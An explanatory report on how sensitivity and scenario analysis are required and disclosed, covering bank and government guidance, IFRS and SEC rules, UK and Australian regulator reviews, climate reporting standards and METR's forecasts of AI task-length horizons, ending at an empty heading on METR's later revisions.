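Researchers who publish a health economic study in a journal have a different guide, the 28-item CHEERS 2022 checklist (Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards). Under it, authors should report all inputs with their values, ranges, sources and assumed distributions, describe how they examined uncertainty, and explain how uncertainty affects the findings. They should also report the effect of the discount rate and time horizon where these apply, and discuss the study's limitations.

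CHEERS covers reporting and leaves the choice of method to the researchers. It is not meant to score a study's quality. A study could vary every input by an arbitrary 20%, one at a time, describe this honestly and still satisfy the checklist, though readers could at least see the arbitrary choice.

### The requirements compared

The table shows what each document calls for in a report or appraisal. "Limits" means the known weaknesses of the model or analysis. Some documents leave the choice of method to the analyst, so a "no" doesn't mean the test is discouraged.

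| Document | Inputs or assumptions named | Ranges justified | Inputs varied jointly | Switching values | Limits stated | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7, US banks (2011) | Yes | Not specifically | Yes, where appropriate | No | Yes | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2, US banks (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SS1/23, UK banks | Yes | Plausible scenarios | Through scenarios | No, but operating boundaries | Yes | Supervisors expect it of banks with approved internal models |
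| Green Book (2022 edition) | Yes | Yes, with an allowance for optimism | For more complex risks | Yes | Yes | Treasury policy, not law |
| Aqua Book (2015 edition) | Yes | In proportion to the stakes | Analyst's choice | No | Yes | Government guidance |
| Circular A-4 (2003 version) | Yes | Plausible values | Compulsory from $1 billion a year | Suggested | Yes | On agencies, through OMB review |
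| Commission toolbox (2023 edition) | Yes | Yes | Recommended | Optional | Yes | Advice to staff, with review by a board |
| NICE manual | Yes | Yes, from evidence | Yes | Optional | Yes | In practice, for companies seeking approval |
| CHEERS 2022 | Yes | Ranges and sources reported | No | No | Yes | Only if a journal requires it |

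## What companies must quantify for investors

The lender can ask to see the planners' spreadsheet, but the company's shareholders usually can't. They depend on what accounting standards and stock market regulators require a company to publish. These rules mainly cover financial instruments whose value moves with market prices and amounts in the accounts that rest on forecasts, such as the expected cost of a lawsuit. They don't require the company to publish a profit forecast, or to tell shareholders that a 10% price cut would turn a $400,000 profit into a loss.

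Listed companies in the UK, the EU and many other places follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the older of which are labelled IAS. US companies follow American accounting standards and the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appear as numbered "Items" in its Regulation S-K.

| Rule | What it covers | Is a sensitivity figure compulsory? | Size of the change |
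|---|---|---|---|
| IAS 1, paragraphs 125–133 | Estimates that could change materially within a year | No, it is one of several options | The company chooses |
| IAS 36, paragraph 134(f) | Goodwill and brands with no fixed life | Yes, if a reasonably possible change would cause a write-down | Whatever would use up the headroom |
| IFRS 7, paragraph 40 | Financial instruments | Yes, for each material market risk | Reasonably possible |
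| SEC Item 303(b)(3) | Critical accounting estimates | Only if material and reasonably available | Not specified |
| SEC Item 305 | Financial instruments | Yes, or one of two alternatives, except at smaller companies | Reasonably possible, normally at least 10% |

### Estimates that could change within a year

Paragraph 125 of IAS 1 requires a company to describe assumptions that carry a significant risk of a material adjustment to assets or liabilities within the next financial year. The company must also give the year-end amounts of the assets and liabilities affected.

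Sensitivities come in only at paragraph 129, which lists four examples of what a company might disclose:

- the nature of the assumption
- how sensitive the amount is to it, and why
- the range of reasonably possible outcomes over the next year, and when the company expects the uncertainty to end
- any changes to past assumptions, if the uncertainty remains

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) supervises company reporting in the UK. According to the FRC's *Judgements and Estimates (IAS 1) 2017* (2017), a company doesn't have to provide all four types of disclosure that IAS 1 lists as examples, but will usually need some of them. If it can't practicably work out the possible effects, paragraph 131 lets it use words instead of figures, but it must warn that next year's outcomes could require a material adjustment. Under paragraph 130, it doesn't have to disclose its budgets or forecasts.

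The one-year limit excludes some very uncertain figures. The cost of dismantling an oil platform in 2050 is hard to estimate, but if the company is unlikely to revise its estimate much in the coming year, paragraph 125 doesn't apply.

IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. The paragraphs on estimates move to IAS 8 as paragraphs 31A to 31I, with the list of examples in 31E. The requirements stay essentially the same.

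### Impairment tests

When a company buys a business for more than the value of its separate assets, it records the difference as goodwill. Each year it has to check that the unit containing the goodwill is still worth the amount in the accounts. If it isn't, the company writes the amount down, which is called an impairment. Headroom is the amount by which the unit's estimated value exceeds the amount in the accounts.

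Suppose a larger group buys the company in the profit example and carries it at $3.5 million. The group expects a profit of $400,000 every year and discounts it at 10%, which gives a value of $4 million (ignoring tax and growth) and headroom of $500,000. That headroom disappears if the discount rate rises to 11.4%, or if annual profit falls to $350,000, which would happen if selling prices were only 1% lower than planned.

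If a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would eliminate the headroom, paragraph 134(f) of IAS 36 requires a company to disclose three figures: the headroom, the value assumed, and how far that value would have to move to eliminate the headroom. The last figure is a switching value, and it must account for the effect of the change on other inputs. For example, if suppliers cut their charges by 50 cents for every $1 the company took off its price, the price could fall by 2% before the headroom disappeared.

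The weakness is that the group's managers decide what counts as reasonably possible. If they decide that a 1% price cut doesn't, they don't have to publish any of this. In surveys by Ben-David and colleagues, finance executives set their ranges for share returns far too narrow. Managers who are that overconfident about their own prices will leave out the figure when shareholders need it.

### Market risk

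Paragraph 40 of IFRS 7 gives companies less discretion. For each type of market risk, such as currency or interest rate risk, a company must show how a reasonably possible change at the year end would have affected profit and equity, and explain its method. A company with a $2 million floating-rate loan, for example, might report that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cost it $20,000 a year.

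A company that manages its risks jointly can report value at risk instead. This is a loss it expects to exceed only rarely, say on one day in 100, and the calculation accounts for rates and prices moving together.

These figures can leave out most of a company's exposure, because they cover only the financial instruments it holds at the year end. Suppose the company that imports its parts owes foreign suppliers $300,000 on that date. If the foreign currency rises 10%, the debt grows by $30,000, and the company reports that amount as its sensitivity. In the earlier currency scenario, the same company went from a profit of $400,000 to a loss of $544,000. Nearly all of that $944,000 drop came from parts it had not yet bought and sales it had not yet made, which IFRS 7 doesn't cover.

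### What counts as a "reasonably possible change"

IFRS attaches no percentage to "reasonably possible". Under the guidance in IFRS 7, companies should consider the economic conditions they operate in and the period until they next publish the figures, usually a year. The guidance excludes remote or worst-case scenarios and stress tests, so shareholders get a milder test than the "severe but plausible" one that bank supervisors want. American accounting standards define "reasonably possible" as more than remote but less than likely, which still covers a wide range of probabilities.

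Companies can easily set the change they test too low. The oil producer EnQuest treated a 10% change in the oil price as reasonably possible in its 2021 accounts, which the FRC's *Judgements and Estimates (IAS 1) 2022* (2022) includes among its good examples. The same review reproduces the assumptions of another producer, Genel Energy, which during 2021 raised its assumed oil price for 2022 from $55 to $75 a barrel, or 36%. Its assumptions for 2024 and 2025 rose by 17%. The year was unusual because prices were recovering from the pandemic, but even Genel's smallest revision was well over 10%.

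The aerospace company Meggitt tested a 15% change in the estimated costs behind one of its provisions because that was the largest annual movement in the previous five years. Such a change would have altered the provision by about £18 million. The FRC found this explanation particularly helpful, and it also lets readers judge the range. If conditions next year are similar to those of the last five, there is a one-in-six chance that next year's movement will be the largest of the six and exceed 15%.

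### What the UK regulator found in company accounts

The two FRC reviews each covered 20 companies. The samples differ too much for a strict comparison, partly because the companies in the 2017 review knew about it in advance.

| | 2017 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 quoted companies, told in advance | 10 oil, gas and mining companies and 10 others, not told |
| Gave a sensitivity or range for at least some estimates | 90% | 9 of the 10 others |
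| Disclosed their commodity price assumptions | 1 of 5 in extractive or related industries | 8 of the 10 oil, gas and mining companies |

Companies mostly gave numbers where another standard, such as those on impairment or pensions, already required them, which makes the 90% less impressive. In the 2017 review, tax was the second most common source of uncertainty, listed by 13 companies, but only two gave a sensitivity or range for it. Nine listed the useful lives of their assets, but none showed how a different life would change the accounts. Only 40% of the sample consistently stated the specific amount at risk. The rest sometimes gave only the total for a balance sheet line, even though the uncertainty might concern a single provision within it.

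Companies also disclosed too much. Just over two thirds listed estimates that didn't seem likely to change materially within a year. Goodwill was a common example. A company would name it as a key uncertainty, then state in another note that no reasonably possible change would cause a write-down. A third of the sample used stock phrases that could have come from any company.

In the 2022 review, one company gave no sensitivity for an item even though its auditor had reported that the reasonable outcomes varied by more than the amount the auditor considered material. A reader could have spotted this failure.

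Glencore's 2021 accounts are a much better example. The mining group valued its interest in the zinc and silver producer Volcan at about $1.3 billion and published the metal prices it had assumed. If both prices were 10% lower, Glencore could have to write off another $470 million, more than a third of the value. A 10% cut in production would cost $530 million. If prices were 10% higher, it could reverse $570 million of earlier write-downs.

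None of the ten companies outside natural resources gave a range of outcomes. The FRC suggests that a range may suit some estimates better than a sensitivity, particularly where the result doesn't change in proportion to the inputs. It gives the example of litigation. Suppose lawyers think there is a 60% chance that a company will lose a case and pay £10 million, and a 40% chance that it will pay nothing. The company would usually record the more likely outcome, £10 million. If the chance of losing were 54% or 66%, the figure would still be £10 million, so a sensitivity test would show no uncertainty, while a range of nil to £10 million would show both possible outcomes.

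The FRC carried out 222 reviews for its *Annual Review of Corporate Reporting 2024/2025*. It raised substantive questions about impairment in 10% of them, down from 12% the year before, and about judgements and estimates in 3%, down from 5%. Some companies had left out sensitivities, or the change that would use up the headroom, when the rules appeared to require them. Others had large investments in unquoted companies but gave no figures for their exposure to market risk.

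The FRC's *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026) reports that the share of reviews leading to substantive questions fell again in 2025/26. Impairment and financial instruments were still among the five most common topics, which now also included fair value measurement. Fewer questions are a good sign, but they don't show that the published ranges are wide enough. The regulator asks a substantive question only when there may be a material breach of the rules, and a company can comply by disclosing the effect of a 10% change in an assumption, even if that assumption changes by more than 10% within the year.

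### The SEC's retreat from compulsory sensitivities

In May 2002, a few months after Enron collapsed, the US SEC proposed a stricter rule that would have required companies to quantify how their reported results depended on each critical accounting estimate. A company could either show the effect of reasonably possible near-term changes in its most important assumptions or recalculate its results using the highest and lowest reasonably possible estimates.

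Companies objected that the proposal would be costly, could mislead readers and might expose them to lawsuits, and the SEC never adopted it. Instead, in December 2003 the SEC issued guidance that companies should analyse how sensitive their critical estimates are to other outcomes that are "reasonably likely" and would have a material effect. They should give numbers when these are reasonably available and material to investors. For example, the SEC expected companies to quantify the effect of changes in the assumed long-term return on a pension fund's investments.

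The SEC turned the guidance into a rule in November 2020. Item 303(b)(3), part of the requirements for management's discussion of results, now requires companies to disclose how sensitive each critical estimate is to the methods and assumptions behind it, "to the extent the information is material and reasonably available". The wording on sensitivity is close to IAS 1's, but the two conditions give management more discretion. A company that has never run the test could argue that the result isn't available, but this is hard to defend if it can rerun the estimate in a spreadsheet within minutes.

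Item 305, which dates from 1997, requires companies to quantify their market risk in one of three forms: a table of the exposed instruments with their values and terms, a sensitivity analysis, or value at risk. A sensitivity analysis should use changes in rates or prices that are reasonably possible over the next year, normally at least 10% of the year-end level.

That minimum is a poor guide when interest rates are low. A company with $1 billion of floating-rate debt at 0.5% could test a 10% increase, to 0.55%, and report a cost of $500,000 a year. US short-term rates rose by more than four percentage points in 2022, which would have cost it over $40 million. The rule calls for a larger change when one is reasonably possible, but few companies in 2021 would have considered a four-point rise.

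### Whether the SEC has changed the rules since 2025

By mid-November 2026, the SEC had proposed exempting many more companies from Item 305 but had not adopted a change to either requirement. The review began in January, when SEC chair Atkins (2026) asked in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* for comments on how to avoid compelling companies to disclose immaterial information.

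In May the SEC proposed to sort companies into just two groups by size. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) reports that the threshold for the larger group would rise from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares. An estimated 81% of reporting companies would qualify for lighter disclosure. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework and Related Disclosure Requirements* lists Item 305 among the requirements the smaller group would no longer have to meet. Many of these companies are already exempt, so the loss of information would come from the mid-sized ones. Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* notes that the larger group would still have to comply.

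The proposal was still pending at the end of October. In November the SEC issued another, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), but it would not amend Item 303 or Item 305.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Financial Executives International (2026), whose reporting committee consists of about 50 senior accountants from very large companies, asked the SEC to cut back Item 305 for companies outside finance. It argues that much of the material repeats the notes to the accounts, where companies already give the fair values of their derivatives and describe the risks. The two do overlap, but a fair value doesn't show how much the derivative would lose if the euro moved by 10%. Without the sensitivity analysis, investors could lose information that isn't in the notes.

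Its argument about hedges is stronger. Suppose a US company expects €1 million from European customers and agrees in advance to sell the euros at $1.10. If the euro rises 10%, the contract loses $110,000, while the sales bring in $110,000 more. Item 305 covers the contract but doesn't require the company to include the future sales, so the published figure can show a loss that the business won't suffer. The finance executives want to leave out fully effective hedges. Showing both the contract and the expected sales would be more informative, because the hedge works only if the customers buy.

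Investors mostly complain that they get too little information. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, counted pages in the latest annual reports of seven of the largest US companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The sections on market risk took up two pages at most, and less than one page at three of the companies. The general descriptions of risk took up 11 to 37 pages, so cutting the sensitivities would do little to shorten the reports.

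Page counts don't measure how much work a disclosure takes. Exxon told the SEC that it spends 20,000 hours preparing its annual report, but that total doesn't show how much time the sensitivities take. Adding sensitivities to an impairment test should take little extra work, since the company has already built the model and only has to run it a few more times. Collecting currency and interest rate positions from dozens of subsidiaries probably takes much longer, though a treasurer who manages those risks needs the same data anyway.

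A company in a lawsuit has a serious reason not to publish a range, because the other side could learn from it how much the company is prepared to pay. IFRS lets companies withhold details about provisions in extremely rare cases when disclosure would seriously harm their position in a dispute. Companies can often avoid the problem by giving one range for several disputes combined. Meggitt reported that its provision for all open tax questions could rise by £4 million or fall by £10 million, so shareholders could see how large the risk was but not what the company expected from any one dispute. Commodity price assumptions seem to be less commercially sensitive than companies sometimes suggest, since eight of the ten natural resource companies in the 2022 review published theirs.

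A sensitivity can also look more exact than it is, especially if readers scale it up or assume it is the same in both directions. At EnQuest, a 10% rise in the oil price would have added $107.9 million to the tax relief it expected to use in future, but a 10% fall would have removed $318.6 million. A reader who saw only the gain would have greatly underestimated the loss. Companies should therefore publish both directions and explain the size of the change. The paper and packaging group Mondi did part of this for its forests, warning that its figures were illustrative and that the estimates could vary by more.

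CFA Institute objects to leaving these decisions to a general test of materiality, because managers have a conflict of interest and investors can't tell what is missing. Its members don't pay to produce the information, so they have little reason to ask for less. But the argument is convincing for impairment, where managers decide whether shareholders see any number by judging what is possible. Requiring companies to always publish the change that would eliminate the headroom, however unlikely they thought it, would add little work. Shareholders could then decide for themselves whether a 1% price cut is reasonably possible.

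## Telling a mention of risk from a quantified scenario

Where accounting rules don't require a figure, companies choose how much detail to give about a risk. The company in the profit example could merely mention the risk by writing "We face price competition", or it could give a quantified scenario by writing "A 10% price cut would turn our $400,000 profit into a $100,000 loss." Many published statements fall between the two.

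### Five levels of detail

The five levels below are a reading aid for classifying such statements, not an established standard. Each level adds something to the one above it.

| Level | What the company adds | How it might describe price competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name of the risk | "We face price competition." |
| 2 | The direction of the effect | "Price competition could reduce our profit." |
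| 3 | The size of the change in the input | "Price competition could force us to cut our price by 10%, which would reduce our profit." |
| 4 | The size of the effect on the forecast | "A 10% price cut would turn our forecast profit of $400,000 into a loss of $100,000." |
| 5 | A reason for the range, a joint change and a threshold that matters | "In the last price war we cut our price by 10% and still lost 10% of our sales. If that happened again, we would lose $170,000. Even with sales as planned, a price cut of more than 3% would put profit below the $250,000 our lender requires." |

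The direction of the effect is obvious for a price cut but not for every risk. An investor who reads "Exchange rates could affect our results" can't tell whether to worry about a strong currency or a weak one.

A level 3 sentence is more useful to a lender who has the planners' spreadsheet than to a shareholder who doesn't, because the lender can enter a price of $45 and get the loss in a few seconds.

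Real statements often meet only part of level 5. The Bank of England's adverse scenario gives a result, inflation of 5.5%, and changes several inputs together. Meggitt changed one estimate by 15% and explained that this was the largest movement in five years. Some statements skip a level. "A recession could cost us $300,000" gives a dollar figure but no change in an input, so a reader can't tell whether the company assumed a mild recession or a deep one, and can't check the arithmetic.

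A detailed statement of risk can still be wrong, because the planners could have left out a cost such as the licence fee. Not every risk needs that much detail. Fixed costs can hardly change, so naming them is enough.

### Tests that look more thorough than they are

A company can publish many figures without showing how much its forecast could change. Suppose it writes, "We tested our plan against price cuts of 5%, 10% and 15% and remain confident in our strategy." The sentence lists the price cuts but not the profit or loss that each would produce. If those were a profit of $150,000, a loss of $100,000 and a loss of $350,000, respectively, a reader who saw them might be less confident in the strategy.

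Companies can also name scenarios that they never ran. "We considered a recession, a price war and a currency crisis" could describe months of modelling or a half-hour conversation. An investor can ask what price and volume the company assumed in the recession, and what profit resulted. If nobody can answer, the company probably never ran the scenario.

Another way to get reassuring results is to test only immaterial drivers. If the planners varied only fixed costs, by 2%, they could truthfully report that profit stayed within 4% of the forecast in every test. A reader who knows the formula will notice that price, unit cost and volume are missing. If a company's model isn't public, a reader can instead compare the risks it discloses with its past losses. ASIC (2026), Australia's financial markets regulator, did this when it read some of the country's first compulsory climate reports. It found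 companies that had previously told investors about financial damage from extreme weather but disclosed no similar risk for the future.

Narrow ranges are harder to spot, because the company may have tested all the right drivers and published all the results:

| Change | Profit |
|---|---|
| Price 2% lower | $300,000 |
| Unit cost 3% higher | $286,000 |
| Volume 10% lower | $280,000 |
| All three together | $87,400 |

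If the company published only the first three rows, it would appear to meet the lender's condition comfortably. But a price cut of just over 3% would break the condition, and so would the three small changes if they came in the same year. The planners may not have meant to mislead anyone, since most people set their ranges too narrow. If the company published the switching value for price, $48.50, next to the 2% range, the lender could see how close the range comes to the limit.

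### Whether investors learn anything from the wording

A mention of risk can give some information even without numbers. In 2002 the SEC asked US companies to identify their critical accounting policies, the ones that depend on the most difficult estimates. Levine and Smith (2008), in *Critical Accounting Policy Disclosures*, studied a large sample of these disclosures. Companies listed six or seven policies on average, and the five most common policies made up about half of all those listed, so much of the content was predictable. But companies were more likely to list a policy if the related account balance was large or variable. When they listed one whose balance was neither, the balance tended to become larger or more variable afterwards.

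Levine and Smith compared how closely share prices followed earnings before and after the SEC's proposal. The link weakened for companies that listed more critical policies than expected, relative to other companies, which suggests that investors trusted earnings less once they knew how many estimates went into them. Investors also had other reasons to distrust accounts, since the proposal came soon after Enron's collapse, but comparing companies with one another reduces that problem. A mention of risk can therefore make investors more cautious about a profit figure, but they still have to guess how cautious to be.

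Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether more specific wording is more useful. They used software to count the specific items in the risk-factor sections of 14,865 US annual reports from 2006 to 2011: names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times. They then divided each section's count by its number of words to get a specificity score. The average section had about five such items per 100 words. A sentence that mentions "our China business" and Microsoft scores higher than the same sentence with "one of our geographic segments" and "one supplier" instead. Accounting students rated 94 of the sections, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores, so the score captures part of what people mean by specific.

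Share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing of a more specific report. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity was associated with 0.08 percentage points of extra movement, compared with an average movement of 4%. Figures accounted for most of the effect, especially dates and sums of money, while the effect of names was not statistically significant.

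Hope and colleagues checked whether companies with specific reports simply had more volatile shares by matching the 2006 scores with share prices from 2001 to 2004, before the risk factors section became compulsory. They found no effect in those years.

Since 2007 Morgan Stanley has required its share analysts to publish values for an optimistic and a pessimistic case along with their main estimate. Hope and colleagues collected 627 sets of these values for companies whose risk sections were in the most specific or least specific fifth of the sample. The gap between the two cases averaged 63% of the main estimate. If analysts judge uncertainty well, shares with wider gaps should end up further from the main estimate a year later. This was true for companies with specific risk sections, but for those with vague sections, the gap had no significant relationship with the size of the error.

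The analysts all worked for one bank, and companies that write specifically may be easier to analyse for other reasons. The result still suggests that the information a company provides limits the quality of an outsider's scenario range. It doesn't show that investors need full quantified scenarios, because the software counted figures without checking whether they linked an input to a result. For example, "We have borrowed $100,000 from Microsoft" gets a high score for specificity but is level 1 at best.

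Companies also have reasons to stay vague. Hope and colleagues found less specific wording at companies that spent more on research and development, which have more to hide from competitors. The law may also encourage long lists of warnings. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, note that risk factors may count as "meaningful cautionary language", which can protect a company if investors sue over a wrong forecast. Levine and Smith describe how the health insurer Centene won the dismissal of one such lawsuit. It had warned investors, in its section on critical policies and elsewhere, that its figures were estimates. A warning can therefore help a company legally even if it doesn't help anyone forecast the company's profit.

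### Using language models to read climate reports

Researchers increasingly use AI language models to read more reports than people could read themselves. In *CHATREPORT*, Ni, Bingler and colleagues (2023) used one to analyse 1,015 sustainability reports. Their tool makes its answers traceable to the report, so readers can check that the model hasn't invented them.

Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, scored the climate reporting of 828 US-listed companies separately for tone, commitment, specificity and the ambition of the companies' targets. Separate scores are useful because a company can sound very committed without giving any figures. Hassani and colleagues conclude that regulators should do more to tie commitments to plans that outsiders can verify.

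*Chitchat with AI* (2025) covers the answers companies gave between 2010 and 2020 to a questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data. The questionnaire is standardised, but the answers vary in tone, depth and language.

Companies can game automated scores. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which tested language models as judges of 1,410 CDP reports, also examined how companies could use such models to polish their own wording, whether or not they meant to mislead. Fluent, specific-sounding prose now takes almost no effort to produce. Having the judging model extract each input change and its result would be safer, because a person can then check whether the result is consistent with the change.

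*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracked mentions of AI risk in company annual reports and found a widening gap between the volume of disclosure and its quality. If the reports are vague because boards lack expertise or internal data, they could improve as companies gain experience. But experience may not help much if companies mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it, or if annual reports tend to use hedged wording anyway.

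### Scenario analysis under IFRS S2

Climate reporting standards go further than the accounting rules by requiring companies to use scenarios. The main international standard is IFRS S2, from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). Its draft would have excused companies that were "unable" to analyse scenarios. The ISSB's *Supplement to AP3A* (2026) records that some respondents feared companies would use this exception to opt out. The board removed it, but accepted methods ranging from written narratives to detailed quantitative models.

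In a chart, the IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent body, recommends a more quantitative approach as a company's exposure to climate risk and its skills and resources increase. A small company with low exposure can write a narrative about one important product. A highly exposed company with the necessary skills or resources has to use a more advanced quantitative approach. A highly exposed company without the skills can start with a narrative and add numbers over the years, but the ISSB won't accept a lack of skills as an excuse if the company could afford to acquire them.

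IFRS S2 requires a company to disclose which scenarios it used, over what period and with what key assumptions, and how it interprets the results for its strategy, but the ISSB states explicitly that the company doesn't have to disclose the results themselves. A company could therefore do a level 5 analysis in private and publish a level 3 description of it. Investors would learn which climate policies the company had assumed but not how those policies would affect its profit. The analysis may also be several years old, because companies can update it in line with their planning cycle, perhaps every three to five years, as long as they reassess their resilience annually.

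### What companies have published in Australia

Australia's version of the standard, AASB S2, became compulsory for the largest companies in financial years starting in 2025. ASIC had received 259 reports by early May 2026. *Mandatory Sustainability Reporting in Practice* (2026), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, reviews 23 of the first reports from listed companies.

AASB S2 has a separate requirement to disclose the expected financial effects of climate risks. Companies should give figures, but they can use words if they can't isolate the effect of a risk, or if the uncertainty is so high that figures wouldn't be useful. Of the 23 companies, 19 used a mixture of words and figures and four used only words. A company could count as mixed after quantifying just some of its risks, so this doesn't mean that 19 companies put a price on everything material. When companies left out figures,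 they gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share of reasons given |
|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty | 61% |
| Data limitations | 19% |
| Effect not separately identifiable | 10% |
| Commercially sensitive | 7% |
| Limited capability | 3% |

Companies seem to have done more scenario analysis than their reports show. They had to run two scenarios, but 13 of the 23 companies ran more, and one ran seven. Eco News' *Australia’s first mandatory climate disclosures reveal wide variation in approach, Finity finds* (2026) covers a review of 26 reports by the consultancy Finity, which found that 24 companies did more scenario analysis than the minimum but their public reports rarely included the detailed findings. The number of scenarios is therefore a poor measure of how much an investor can learn.

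Twenty of the 23 companies in the Mallesons review described financial effects one risk at a time, and three gave a combined figure. Mallesons warns that separate figures can create "a false sense of precision" if the company ignores interactions or counts the same loss twice. The profit model's level 5 example has the same problem, since adding the separate effects of the lower price and the lost sales would overstate the fall in profit by $50,000. A combined figure avoids this, but readers can't interpret it unless the company explains how it combined the risks.

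The regulator, ASIC, complained in *Reporting and audit update issue 1* that voluntary scenario analysis lacked detail about its assumptions. It has since seen more and better information in compulsory reports, though some companies still don't explain why they included or omitted something. According to International Adviser's *ASIC publishes eight key actions for organisations drafting sustainability reports* (2026), ASIC reviewed 40 reports and then advised companies to consider carefully whether they can quantify financial effects and, if they can't, to make sure that readers understand why. The AICD, the Australian institute for company directors, reports that directors on some boards have tested decisions not to quantify as significant judgements.

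The missing figures could be large. Johnston (2026) reports in *Australia's biggest companies yet to face up to climate risk* that the few big Australian companies that have done the calculations expect material effects on their cash flows and earnings. Companies with the most at stake may also be the most likely to do the calculations, so the rest may not face losses as large.

Requiring companies to publish figures can change their behavior as well as inform investors. *Unmitigated?* (2026) cites research which found that after a UK rule required listed companies to report their emissions, they cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. However, a company can estimate last year's emissions from its own records, while a scenario for 2050 depends on policies and technologies that don't exist yet.

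### When words may be better than numbers

Some companies have good reason to say that a risk is too uncertain to quantify. The ISSB gives the example of climate-driven migration, which might disrupt a company's supply chain. Nobody has a record of past errors in forecasting such disruption, and an expert asked for a range would mostly be guessing. If the company published a loss of "$40 million by 2050", investors might put the figure directly into their own models. Levine and Smith quote a 1991 warning by the accounting scholar William Beaver that a single number "creates the appearance of certainty when it does not exist". Publishing a range doesn't solve this problem if both ends are made up.

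Jay Hartig, representing the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, raised a related objection to the SEC's 2002 proposal. He argued that showing the effect of one changed assumption could mislead investors, and that working through all the combinations would be complex and increasingly speculative. He was right that single changes can mislead, but a company doesn't have to publish every combination. One joint scenario with a plausible narrative, such as the price war in the level 5 example, would correct the worst misunderstandings.

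Companies also worry about liability. A February 2026 Australian court decision about the gas producer Santos confirmed that companies need reasonable grounds for emissions goals and other statements about the future, according to Mallesons. An appeal was pending in April. A cautious lawyer might well advise against publishing a loss estimate for 2050 that rests on a guess.

A switching value avoids much of this difficulty, because calculating one requires a model but no probability or range. Suppose the company emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and doesn't know whether the government will tax it. The planners can still calculate that a tax of $15 a tonne would reduce profit to the lender's $250,000, and that a tax of $40 would eliminate it. Publishing those two figures doesn't commit the company to a forecast of climate policy, and investors can use them whether they expect a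 tax of $10 or $60.

Many of the companies that cited measurement uncertainty could probably have stated the value at which a key variable would start to matter. Mallesons found that they often named the main variables behind the uncertainty and explained what they would need to quantify the effect later.

Switching values still depend on the model's other assumptions. If the company could pass half the tax on to customers without losing sales, the two figures would double to $30 and $80. If volume were 10% lower, a tax of about $3 would be enough to break the lender's condition. The company would have to publish those assumptions too, and investors would still have to judge for themselves how likely each tax is.

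Migration is harder to quantify because the company has no formula connecting it to profit. The planners can start later in the chain of events, with the supply of parts. If the company had nothing to sell for six and a half weeks, it would lose 12,500 sales and profit would fall to the lender's limit, assuming that customers don't come back later and fixed costs continue. These figures are the same whether migration, a flood or a strike stops the deliveries. The company can then describe in words how such a long interruption might happen.

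## How forecasts of AI progress have been tested

Forecasts of AI progress are hard to test because the data cover only a few years and a few dozen AI models, and forecasters disagree about the shape of the trend. Governments and AI developers are already making plans that depend on that trend. Two forecasts from spring 2025 included enough detail to check. One is from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the other is from the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years.

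### METR's time horizon

METR rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each AI system about eight times on each one, and fitted this curve:

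probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, which is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the AI completes about half the time. It was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

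Horizons doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon, which takes 6.5 doublings. Counting from o3's release gives these dates:

| Doubling time | Basis | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Slow end of the interval | July 2029 |
| 207 days | Whole period | December 2028 |
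| 166 days | Fast end of the interval | April 2028 |
| 143 days | 2024 models only | November 2027 |

METR's central date, mid-2029, is slightly later than the table suggests because o3 was above the trend line.

### What METR varied

Kwa and colleagues tested how sensitive their forecast date was to several sources of error, making 10,000 random changes for each. They redrew the sample of tasks, runs and AI models, changed the settings used to fit the curves, and added random errors to the human times. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide, starting in mid-2028, though the paper gives its end as mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2030 in the discussion. Using only the trend from 2024 and 2025 made more difference. It moved the date earlier, to around 2027, but that trend was based on just seven leading models.

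The date is this stable partly because, under exponential growth, even a large error in the length of the horizons moves it relatively little. If every horizon were 10 times too long, the date for reaching a one-month horizon would slip by 3.3 doublings, or less than two years.

The test did not cover whether the tasks resemble real work or whether the trend will change, and METR attributed most of its uncertainty to these two questions. It named possible causes of a change in the trend, such as training AI systems to act more independently, slower growth in computing power, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, it gave at most the direction of the effect, which is level 2 of the five levels of detail.

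The paper's data allow a rough estimate of the effect of one of the omissions. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems' results were in line with the contractors' times. If the target is a month of work for someone who already knows the code, the horizon has to be 5 to 18 times longer, which adds 1.3 to 2.4 years at 207 days per doubling. That is about the width of the published interval. The gap may be smaller for long tasks, since a newcomer has time to learn the code.

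Forecasts also depend on how reliable the AI is required to be. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from METR's figures that if AI can do a task half the time now, it will do it 80% of the time about 14 months later.

### METR's later revisions

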